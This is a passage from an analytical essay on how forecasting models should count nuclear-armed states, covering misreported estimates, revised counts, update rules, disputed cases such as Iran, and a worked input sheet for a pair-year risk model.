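A model based on possession can therefore use the 55% only with a note about the difference. If the forecasters followed the rule closely, their figure excludes untested bombs, and they would presumably give a somewhat higher chance that a tenth state will have nuclear weapons by the deadline. If they answered the question in the title and ignored the rule, the 55% may already include untested bombs.

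### Four errors in print

A writer who leaves out the uncertainty about a suspected arsenal can make it seem confirmed, as the CIA did when it told Congress in 2002 that North Korea had one nuclear weapon and possibly two. A correct statement would have been, "The CIA thinks North Korea probably has one or two nuclear weapons, although the country has neither tested nor declared any."

The present count should also exclude any arsenal that Iran may build later. According to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), US intelligence assesses that Iran's supreme leader wants a warhead that a long-range missile could carry. If the assessment is right, it is a reason to raise the forecast, but the present count should stay at nine.

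Writers also report capability in a way that suggests intent. Graves writes that besides the nine nuclear-armed states, another 32 "have sufficient fissile material to make nuclear weapons if they wish". The words "if they wish" keep his sentence accurate, but others can easily drop them when repeating the number. In November 2025 the news feed beside NMorrison's question on Metaculus included a Daily Mail headline about "the FORTY countries which could blow the world apart". At least 31 of those forty have no nuclear weapons. A better sentence about Graves's 32 would be "Thirty-two more states had enough fissile material for nuclear weapons, but this does not show that any of them wanted to build one."

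A list of states capable of building a bomb can also omit those most interested in having one. According to Wikiversity, the 32 include neither Turkey nor Saudi Arabia, although Saudi leaders have openly said they would acquire a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

Graves also repeated the old figure of 32 without its date. He was writing in about 2019 and used the present tense, but Wikiversity dates the estimate to 2003. Adding his nine to the 32 would give 41 states, which isn't correct for either year. The corrected sentence should therefore begin "In 2003".

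Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported in November that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The article also explains that inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since June 2025, but anyone who copied only the sentence with the number would leave that out. It would be safer to give the date of the estimate, 13 June 2025, beside the number.

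The best-known scenario presented as a forecast is Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Yusuf and others repeat it without its condition. Adding the condition corrects this: "Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 if efforts to control the weapons failed."

A writer could easily make a similar mistake today with Metaculus. In one question, 29 forecasters gave a 75% chance of ten or more nuclear-armed states by 2035 under one outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, and 61% under the other. Without either condition, 74 forecasters gave 80%. Metaculus annulled the 61% forecast after the election, so anyone quoting it now would be giving a probability that assumes an election result that did not happen.

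### Keeping old counts beside new ones

A correctly stated count can still change later, even for a date long past. Similarly, statistical offices publish a first estimate of economic growth soon after a quarter ends, then revise it as better data arrive. Economists call each published version a vintage, and they keep the old ones so that they can judge a past forecast by the figures the forecaster had.

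SIPRI (2013) counted eight nuclear-armed states at the start of 2013, leaving out North Korea, which had first tested a device more than six years earlier. A year later, SIPRI (2014) counted nine. The Moscow Times quoted SIPRI's explanation, an "emerging consensus in the expert community" that North Korea had made a small number of weapons and not just crude explosive devices. The count rose mainly because experts' beliefs had changed, but someone comparing the two editions might think that North Korea had become nuclear-armed during 2013.

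| State and date | Recorded then | Recorded now | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, end of 1967 | Suspected programme, no declared weapon | Nuclear-armed | Evidence gathered by outsiders; Israel still declares nothing |
| South Africa, 1990 | Suspected programme, no declared weapon | Nuclear-armed from 1982 to 1991 | The president's disclosure in 1993 |
| North Korea, 2002 | One weapon, possibly two (CIA) | Probably none | Later doubts about the CIA's estimate |
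| North Korea, January 2013 | Absent from SIPRI's eight | Nuclear-armed since 2006 | SIPRI's new judgement in 2014 |

Revisions can go in either direction, as the two North Korean rows show. South Africa's arsenal became public only after it was dismantled, so no model built before 1993 could have included it with confidence. It now adds roughly 60 pair-years to the record. Dating North Korea's entry from SIPRI's 2014 edition would remove about 58 of the 1,581 pair-years since 1949, or 4%. Neither change would alter a risk estimate much.

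Which column to use depends on the question. An estimate of past accident risk should use the latest record, while a study of deterrence also needs the older column as a guide to what rivals believed. An analyst should judge a forecaster by what the forecaster could have known, but score the forecast against the best current evidence.

### What should move the count to ten

A nuclear test should be enough to add a state to the count if outside experts agree on which state carried it out. The 1979 flash recorded by the Vela satellite would not have met this standard. A test might use up a state's only device, as India's did in 1974. Even then, it seems better to raise the count at once and revise the entry date later, because outsiders will rarely know how soon a second device will be ready.

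A government's declaration that it has nuclear weapons should also be enough to count the country as nuclear-armed if other evidence makes the declaration credible. Under this rule, North Korea would have entered the count in February 2005, twenty months before its first test, and Iran would have stayed out in 2006 despite Ahmadinejad's claim.

A state that has neither tested nor declared a weapon should be added to the count only when several independent assessments agree that it has one. Israel is counted on this basis. The assessments have to draw on different evidence, which can be hard to establish from outside. NMorrison's rule accepts confirmation by a single major intelligence agency. Relying on one agency is less risky for a test than for a hidden arsenal. The CIA's claim about North Korea shows how one agency can be wrong about a hidden arsenal.

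Even agencies of the same government may disagree. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts American officials' estimates of how far the US bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had set back the country's nuclear programme. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at a few months, the defence secretary at years and President Trump at decades. The Pentagon's spokesman later put it at one to two years. Even if they had all agreed, an analyst should have counted their estimates as one assessment, because they would still have relied largely on the same government's intelligence.

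The forecast should rise if a state has enough fissile material for a bomb, withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or has a leader who wants a warhead, but the count should stay at nine. The count should fall to eight only if a state dismantles all its weapons and inspectors can confirm it.

### Recording a disputed case

SIPRI (2016) handled doubtful evidence in a practical way. Its table of nuclear forces listed ten warheads for North Korea but left them out of the world total of 15,395, and SIPRI disclosed the omission in a note below the table. It also left the year of Israel's first test blank. By 2026 SIPRI was including North Korea's estimated 60 warheads in the total.

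A disputed state should likewise have its own line beside the main count, giving the evidence for and against possession, the date of the last review and the reason for including or excluding the state. As of December 2026, Iran needs such a line even though there is no public evidence that it has a bomb. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium as highly enriched as Iran's, and the agency has missed more than a year of these checks. The Associated Press reports that Iran has told the agency that talks about resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks. Croucher adds that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels near Natanz after the 2025 strikes.

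An analyst who thinks the dispute over the count could affect a decision should run the model with both nine and ten states. At the illustrative rate of 0.0001 per pair-year, the yearly risk is 0.36% with nine states (36 pairs) and 0.45% with ten (45 pairs).

### A worked input sheet

The sheet below is for a model that uses possession as its definition.

| Row | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
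| Definition | A state that analysts judge to have its own nuclear weapons, whatever its legal status or public statements. Excludes threshold states and states that only host another country's weapons. |
| Present count | 9 states (36 pairs) in January 2026. Source: SIPRI, 8 June 2026. Last checked against news reports of 1 December 2026. Disputed: Iran, not counted. |
| Forecast | 55% chance that a new state develops and tests a nuclear weapon before 1 January 2030. Source: Metaculus, 63 forecasters, 5 June 2026. The rule leaves out untested weapons. |
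| Update rule | Add a state after an attributed test, a credible declaration or agreement among independent assessments. Remove one after verified dismantlement. Date each change, keep the old entry and get a new forecast. |

The forecast in the sheet is six months old, and if the yearly chance is constant, the 55% should have fallen to about 50% by now. If the analyst uses 50%, ignores the difference between testing and possession, and assumes that at most one state will arm and none will disarm, the expected number of pairs at the start of 2030 is 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 45 = 40.5. The present-count row stays at 36.
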